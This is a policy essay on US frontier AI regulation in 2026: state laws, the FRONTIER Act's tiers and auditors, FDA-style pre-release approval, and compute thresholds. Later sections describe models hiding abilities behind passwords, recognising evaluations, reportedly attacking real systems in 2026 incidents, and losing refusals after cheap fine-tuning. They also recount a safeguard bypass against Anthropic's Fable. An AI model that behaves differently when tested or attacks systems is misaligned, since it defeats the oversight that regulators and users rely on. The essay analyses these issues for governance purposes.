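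New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Like California's law, it focuses on developers with revenue above $500 million, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027. New York assigned oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

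Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction required this, and suspects that the three states coordinated their laws.

All three states rely on companies to describe their own precautions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says legislators are converging on published safety frameworks, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems right as a start, but a company is safer from prosecution if it publishes vague promises than if it publishes specific ones the state can enforce. The fines don't correct this, since $1 million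 is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue under the California definition. Without an auditor, California also has to learn of most broken promises from the company or a whistleblower.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, Kelley (2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging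 Face, which hosts AI models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The July text sorts developers into three tiers, measuring money over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. Companies in a higher tier must also meet every requirement of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
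|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register; publish and follow a risk framework; hire an auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use every three months |
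| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation |

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, licensed by government, that assesses a developer's safety measures. While the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's other measures against catastrophic risk are good enough. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

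Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO sends an assessment report at least every six months to the company and, simultaneously, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether those fixes are adequate. The company must send the government a full response, including the IVO's opinion, within 30 days of the original report. If a new discovery overturns an earlier conclusion, the IVO must issue a further report within a week. Sending the report to both parties at once is sensible because the company gets no chance to soften a draft before officials see it.

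The standard the IVO would apply is much less clear than the timetable. A company passes if the anticipated benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. Suppose a model might speed up drug discovery by years but also has a small chance of helping to start an epidemic. Two competent organisations could disagree about that chance by a factor of 100 and reach opposite verdicts. Read literally, the test also lets a company run a larger risk of catastrophe if its product is more useful. An IVO would probably check instead whether the company follows good industry practice, which resembles the customary standard that Choi describes for doctors.

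The bill covers internal use more thoroughly than most. The IVO must assess the risks of models that a very large developer uses only internally, and the Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer to stop such use. These provisions close much of the gap that Kwon and Casper found in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

Such an emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds one must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without advance notice if there is no time for it. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, during which the company can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify it. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new one. Companies that disobey face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people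 who wilfully disobey face up to ten years in prison.

An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the restricted model and, unless the Secretary of Commerce said otherwise, any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape the order by distilling the model into a new one. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary were unwilling to act, nobody else in the executive branch could do so on that ground.

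### Four invented developers

The tiers depend on compute, revenue and spending together, which produces some strange results. The companies below are fictional, and their revenue and spending figures cover 36 months.

| Developer | Largest training run | AI development spending | Revenue | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | 4 × 10²⁶ | $14 billion | $9 billion | Very large |
| Bexley | 2 × 10²⁶ | $4 billion | $900 million | Large |
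| Corwen | 3 × 10²⁶ | $6 billion | $20 million | Frontier developer only |
| Dunmore | 8 × 10²⁵ | $12 billion | $7 billion | None |

This approach treats Ashdown and Bexley roughly as a legislator would want. Bexley would have fewer obligations in California because its revenue of about $300 million a year is below the state's threshold for a large developer.

Corwen is funded by investors and does not release its models. Its revenue is too low to trigger the requirements for a framework, an annual audit and quarterly reports on internal use, and it has no release reports to publish. It would have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it, but no outsider would be inside the company to notice that an order was needed. Such a company is plausible. When Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they planned to sell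 nothing until they had built an AI far more capable than people.

Dunmore spends almost as much as Ashdown but escapes supervision altogether. It could have divided its $12 billion among many models below the threshold, or spent much of it on distillation, data and experiments. The government couldn't even issue an emergency order, because such orders cover only models above 10²⁶ operations. All four companies would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger if their spending went to general-purpose AI and was spread evenly over the three years.

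Two other provisions make Dunmore's exemption harder to correct. The Under Secretary may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let developers do more with less compute. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. As drafted, the restriction protects developers of any AI model, including developers that fall below the federal tiers. Dunmore would have no duties under the federal law, and no state could require it to hire an auditor.

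Congress could fix this by applying the law to any company that passes either a compute threshold or a very high spending threshold. It would need to define the spending carefully, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, or a carmaker with a $10 billion self-driving programme would have to retain an IVO. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept using compute alone to decide which firms take on company-wide duties as a reasonable intermediate step, though Dunmore shows the drawback of stopping there.

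### What an inspector can find

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could ask a very large developer for unredacted records and for access to its staff and systems. Suppose the IVO inspecting the fictional Ashdown uses this access to study how fast the company's research is moving, and finds that new models now take half as long to develop as they did a year earlier, mainly because AI agents do much of the work. Ashdown's latest risk report mentioned only a slight speed-up.

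The speed of a developer's research affects how long a government has to prepare for the next model. It isn't a property of any single model, so a pre-release test wouldn't reveal it, and neither would a register of chips. In this example, the company's own account of its speed was also too low, and catching that kind of error is an inspector's job.

Ashdown might then redact most of the supporting evidence before publishing the IVO's report, arguing that it could help other developers accelerate. That could well be true, since rivals would want a detailed account of how AI speeds up research. But readers would have to take the IVO's finding largely on trust, and the company under examination would have chosen what to remove.

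The bill would let a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the published report, but the developer would have to describe and justify each redaction. The Under Secretary could read the original and decide whether the company had removed too much. Officials would know more than they do now, provided the department employed people able to understand the reports.

The White House has pursued outside auditing without waiting for Congress. In September 2026 it reached an accord with six companies that set a deadline of 31 December for outside auditors. An accord can come much faster than a statute, but it covers only the developers that sign it.

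### Small firms, affiliates and foreign developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan are troubled most by the objection that small firms may become dangerous. If models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a spending trigger would miss most of the companies that made such models. They reply that the leading firms would still need supervision, because new kinds of danger would tend to appear at those firms. They admit that they lack "any very good answer" for everything behind the frontier. A second set of company rules might work if only a few firms were involved. Restrictions on who may possess a capable model would threaten personal liberty, so Ball and Ramakrishnan put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure against attack.

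Their reply shows that supervising companies mostly provides warning here. If Ashdown discovers a dangerous ability and has to report it, the government gets some time before smaller firms can reproduce it. That time helps only if hospitals, software companies and power grid operators use it to prepare. Howell (2026) similarly argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do the job alone.

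A large company might also try to split itself up so that no single part crosses the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a better answer to this problem. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tactics for decades. Under banking law they check whether the same people control two companies, and under labour law they check whether several firms really operate as one enterprise. With so few companies at the frontier, it would also be easy to notice if one suddenly split into five.

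The FRONTIER Act follows this advice by adding affiliates' money together, but the July draft carelessly defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled or jointly controlled in that way. California's definition also covers direct control. Read literally, the federal definition could leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns outright and directly. A court might well reject that reading, and Congress could fix the definition with a few words.

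Affiliate rules don't apply when senior researchers leave to start an independent company. The new company has their knowledge but starts with no spending history or revenue. Under the House bill, it could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and stay in the lowest tier until its revenue passed $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause about planned spending would cover it in its first year if it had raised enough money.

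The bill would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. Its definition includes any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which nominally covers a Chinese or French company with American customers. But fines would be difficult to collect from a company with no American assets, and American inspectors can't freely enter offices abroad. An emergency order would have somewhat more effect, because it also binds anyone who knowingly works with the developer to evade it. For example, an American cloud company that kept running a restricted model for the developer could be liable. These measures wouldn't do much about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

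### Who pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay the people who inspect them. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, so an auditor who is strict can lose the client and the income. The record of financial auditing is mixed. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts.

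The bill has several safeguards against this. An annual auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and must disclose where its money comes from. It can lose the licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were really independent.

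Those rules leave the developer free to pick the most accommodating IVO on the list. They also give injured people very little recourse, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be necessary for anyone to take on the work, since no small organisation could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But it removes an IVO's main financial reason to refuse a bad client, so the threat of losing its licence is nearly the only deterrent left.

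Congress could let the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each company and collect the fee through the government. The developer would still pay, but it couldn't reward a lenient IVO with another contract. This would work only if there were several IVOs to choose from, and the bill's sponsors seem unsure how soon there will be even one. The bill's assessment requirement begins no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. Until then, a very large developer would have to satisfy only the auditor who checks whether it kept its own promises.

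## Approving models before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce intervened. An approval rule instead keeps the model off the market until the government agrees that the developer has shown it to be acceptable. People who propose this for AI usually have in mind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs.

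### How a drug gets to market

A company first studies a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the FDA the results, the details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for testing it on people. The company may start these tests 30 days later if an ethics board agrees and the FDA has not put the plan on hold.

In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives the first real indication of whether the drug works. In phase 3, researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients. They commit beforehand to a main measure of success, such as the number of heart attacks within two years, so that the company can't look through the results afterwards and pick a measure that makes the drug look good.

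The company then applies for approval. The FDA checks within 60 days that the application is complete. For most new drugs it aims to decide within another ten months, or six if the drug would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Its reviewers reanalyse the trial data, may inspect the factory, and settle the wording of the label. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works for the use on the label, and the benefits have to outweigh the risks.

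BIO, the American biotechnology industry's association, calculated how drugs fared at each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Share that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 3.3 years |
| FDA review | 91% | 1.3 years |

Multiplying the four rates gives about 8 per cent, so roughly one drug in 13 that entered phase 1 reached the market, after 10.5 years on average. The FDA rejected fewer than one application in ten. Companies had already abandoned most of the drugs that failed, usually after disappointing trials. The FDA's power to refuse approval therefore has most of its effect years before the agency uses it, because it leads companies to run trials that they would otherwise shorten or skip.

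Even these trials are too small and too short to detect every rare or slow effect, so doctors and companies keep reporting side effects after approval. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people had used it by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. A trial had found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo.

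Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly sending back the application for more evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and get the FDA's approval before selling it.

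### Whether a model resembles a drug

Drug approval works because the product has a stated purpose and stays the same after the trial, the company and the agency agree in advance on what counts as success, and the agency can refuse approval. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put probabilities on many of the harms, those harms can spread, and many different actors build and adapt each system. A bad model can hurt people who have never used it, whereas most of the risk from a bad drug falls on the patient who takes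 it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more hopeful in *Safe before sale* (2023). It wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, as drug companies do, and regulators to examine evidence throughout a model's life. Industry fees would fund the work. Continued review partly answers the objection that a developer may alter a model soon after a regulator approves it for release.

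Some changes would still have to trigger a new review, which raises Ball and Ramakrishnan's problem of defining a "new model". Requiring approval for every adjustment would mean reviewing each large developer almost constantly. But if only new pre-training runs needed approval, a developer could greatly change a model's abilities in post-training without it. A workable rule would probably list the changes that require a new review, such as a large gain on a test of dangerous abilities or the removal of a safeguard.

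Defining a model's purpose is also a problem, though drug regulators have never completely solved it for drugs either. American doctors may prescribe drugs for uses the FDA hasn't approved, and about one in five prescriptions is for such a use. A general-purpose model has no label specifying approved uses. Governments have dealt with this by assessing something much narrower than the FDA does, such as whether a model would substantially help someone attack a computer network. Carpenter and Ezell's objections are weaker against a review of one or two dangerous abilities than against approval of everything a model might do.

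The narrower question still needs an agreed measure, and good behaviour in testing is weak evidence about rare failures. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3 in 3,000. By the same reasoning, a model that behaves well in 10,000 test conversations could still fail in 3 out of 10,000, which would be 30,000 failures a day across 100 million daily conversations. The real rate could be higher, because this calculation assumes that real users resemble the testers, and attackers deliberately try things that the testers didn't.

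The veto is the only one of the four conditions that a legislature can create by itself. Congress had not created one for AI when the executive branch began holding models back from release in the summer of 2026.

### Washington's reviews in 2026

CAISI already tested some models by agreement. It had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined.

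On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump had rejected a draft in May that allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

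The order's trigger is a better indicator of danger than model size because it measures an ability directly. However, it covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not trigger it.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

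On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. In later tests, it found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result,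 but Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order.

Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers still found a bypass that worked after launch, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious it was. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting one. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. In drug approval, companies and the FDA agree on how to judge the results before a trial begins.

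Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, while Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for everyone. The two products had the same weights, so the approval in effect covered a list of customers. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to conditions that, according to DW, included proactively looking for security risks.

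During the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. About 20 customers got access at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI submitted names, and officials responded to them. The company complied but objected to this process as a long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

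Like a clinical trial, a staged release of this kind starts with a few users before reaching many, but it lacks the parts of a trial that produce evidence. Nobody announced in advance what the first 20 customers' experience was supposed to establish, or what result would have stopped the wider launch.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Fortune (2026) named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those at a meeting about it on 4 August. In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to release it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Keeping the test questions secret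 is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them. But that doesn't justify withholding the timetable, the standard for holding a model back, or the way to contest a decision, all of which the FDA publishes for its own reviews.

### The legal basis of the June directive

The Commerce directive was an "is informed" letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send one privately to a single company, telling it that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately. Earlier letters of this kind had blocked sales of advanced chips to China.

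According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the government to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The directive went far beyond military-intelligence users and applied to every foreigner, including Canadians and the company's own foreign researchers.

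Export law also had to cover people who only use a model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. The deemed-export rule covers only releases of technology or source code, and a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software wasn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export law, a step that would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

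Commerce could answer that distillation lets foreign developers extract a model's abilities through its replies, so access amounts to release. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations exempt object code, the form of software a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, suggested a better argument, that some individual replies could count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for building controlled cyber tools. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such replies.

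A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls. In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the directive or needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The directive had a basis in statute, but it relied on a reading of that statute that departed from the department's published advice.

### Licensing in practice

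Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball described it as informal licensing without consistent rules (both quoted in Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Representative Trahan complained that officials were choosing company by company, with no law or process. In July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners given early access to their cybersecurity models.

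The White House denies that it approves models before release. When GPT-5.6 went on general release, an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed out that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

The order's wording is narrower than that. It provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, and a later section leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI was then asked to limit GPT-5.6 while the best models of Anthropic, its chief rival, were offline by government order. OpenAI could legally have refused, but its lawyers would have had to consider what had happened to Anthropic. The critics have the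 stronger argument for June and July. It is harder to judge how the August framework operates, because its terms are secret.

If this was licensing, it was poor licensing. A drug company knows the standard it must meet and when to expect a decision, and it gets written reasons for a refusal, whereas Anthropic received a letter on a Friday evening that gave no details of the security concern.

### Proposed American laws and the European rules

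Anthropic's June statement supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. The company's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make that power hard to use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the private evaluators who tested models would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar standard of imminent risk but would let the Secretary issue a provisional order first and argue about it afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

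Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger draft bill, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. The company could then go to federal court. Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were leading the talks, and the negotiators had not released any text by mid-September. In December the debate turned to Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Transformer covered on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

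An important detail in any such bill is what happens if officials do nothing. Under drug law, the product stays off the market. Under Anthropic's draft, the model goes on sale, as a new drug did before 1962. An understaffed agency therefore causes delay under drug law and lets dangerous products through under Anthropic's draft. Legislators who doubt that the government can hire enough competent testers have to choose between these outcomes.

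The European Union also lets developers decide whether to release a model. Its AI Act requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk, including through simulated attacks. Companies that sign the law's code of practice agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market, but they needn't wait for a reply. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

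Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a released model itself, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a model that runs on the provider's servers, because withdrawal takes effect within hours.

### Ways around a review

The simplest way for a developer to avoid pre-release approval is to keep the model for internal use, the gap that Kwon and Casper identified. An approval rule could also cover internal use, but the agency would then need inspectors who could find out what the company was running internally.

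Developers could also dispute whether a release counts as a new model. American law lets companies sell dietary supplements without FDA approval, and between 2007 and 2016 the agency identified 776 products sold as supplements that contained undeclared drug ingredients. AI companies already label some releases as "previews", "betas" or minor version updates, and a rule that covered only new models would lead them to use those labels more often.

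Blocking a release may also achieve little if similar models are available elsewhere. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the work that prompted the June directive. An American approval agency could refuse permission to sell such a model in the United States, but it couldn't stop a hacker abroad from using it.

### What a test can find

A test for dangerous abilities can understate what a model can do, because testers may phrase the task badly, allow too little inference compute or omit a tool that a skilled user would add. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning, tool use and better prompting. Most of them improved performance on a relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold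 increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A model that fails a hacking test before release may therefore pass it months later with better prompts or tools, even if its weights have not changed.

Testers can reduce this problem if the developer lets them fine-tune the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. An approval agency should insist on fine-tuning access, since testers who can only prompt the model will find much less.

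Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret if the model can recognise the test, even though it may not behave differently as a result. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test. In several 2026 incidents, models attacked real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

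An approval test can mislead regulators if a product behaves differently during it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run cleanly during it, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Monitoring an AI model in real use could reveal a similar difference, but the regulator would get that evidence only after release. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the deception deliberately, and investigators could find it in the software. If an AI model learned during training to behave better when tested, its developer might not know.

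Approving a model with particular safeguards also provides little assurance about the model after a customer has changed it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid much of its training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI ran that fine-tuning on its own servers, so it could at least screen the examples or close the account.

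### One hundred models

Suppose developers submit 100 models for approval in a year, and 5 of them are dangerous. The test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. On average the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

About one in 170 of the models the test clears is dangerous, compared with one in 20 of all the models tested. But about two thirds of the models it flags are harmless. If each flag led to a further 90-day review, developers of harmless models would lose a total of 855 days.

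The test misses an average of half a dangerous model a year. If its errors are independent, it catches all five dangerous models in 59 per cent of years (0.9⁵). In the other 41 per cent, at least one dangerous model reaches the public with the government's approval. If some models recognise the test and its catch rate falls to 50 per cent, this happens in 97 per cent of years.

If the agency used a stricter test that caught 98 per cent of dangerous models but flagged 30 per cent of harmless ones, it would miss at least one dangerous model in about 10 per cent of years. Developers of harmless models would lose 2,565 days. Whether the extra delay is worthwhile depends mainly on whether anyone can stop a missed model and how much harm it does before then.

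### When nobody can withdraw the model

A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model the way Merck withdrew Vioxx or Anthropic took Fable offline in an evening. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. Approval of a closed model therefore also has to cover the developer's security, because theft of the weights would make the model an open one.

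For an open-weight model, the agency would be approving every version that anyone might later make. Filters on the developer's servers are irrelevant, and so are refusals that someone can remove by fine-tuning. Testers have to look for the worst version a capable attacker could build. In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as good as it could make it at biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, and OpenAI released the weights. This was a much better test than asking the ordinary model dangerous questions, although it couldn't account for fine-tuning methods not yet invented.

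Developers may be able to make some abilities harder to add back. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, and their general performance didn't suffer. They could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so an agent that could search online might find the missing information and use it.

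## Using training compute as a legal threshold

No agency could attack every new model as thoroughly as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, so lawmakers need an easy way to pick out the models that deserve the effort. Most have chosen training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Biden introduced it in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold.

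Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe the advantages of a compute threshold in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Nobody can train a model without compute, and two people can measure it and agree on the amount. Developers can estimate it in advance because they have to reserve the chips. It also costs so much that a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups. Most importantly, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Testing for dangerous abilities would be a better guide to danger, but it isn't possible until the model exists.

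### Calculating the total

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (mostly weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 comes from the operations each weight takes part in per token, which are about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the weight.

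Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

| Model | Training compute | Compared with the EU line (10²⁵) | Compared with the US line (10²⁶) |
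|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.3% |

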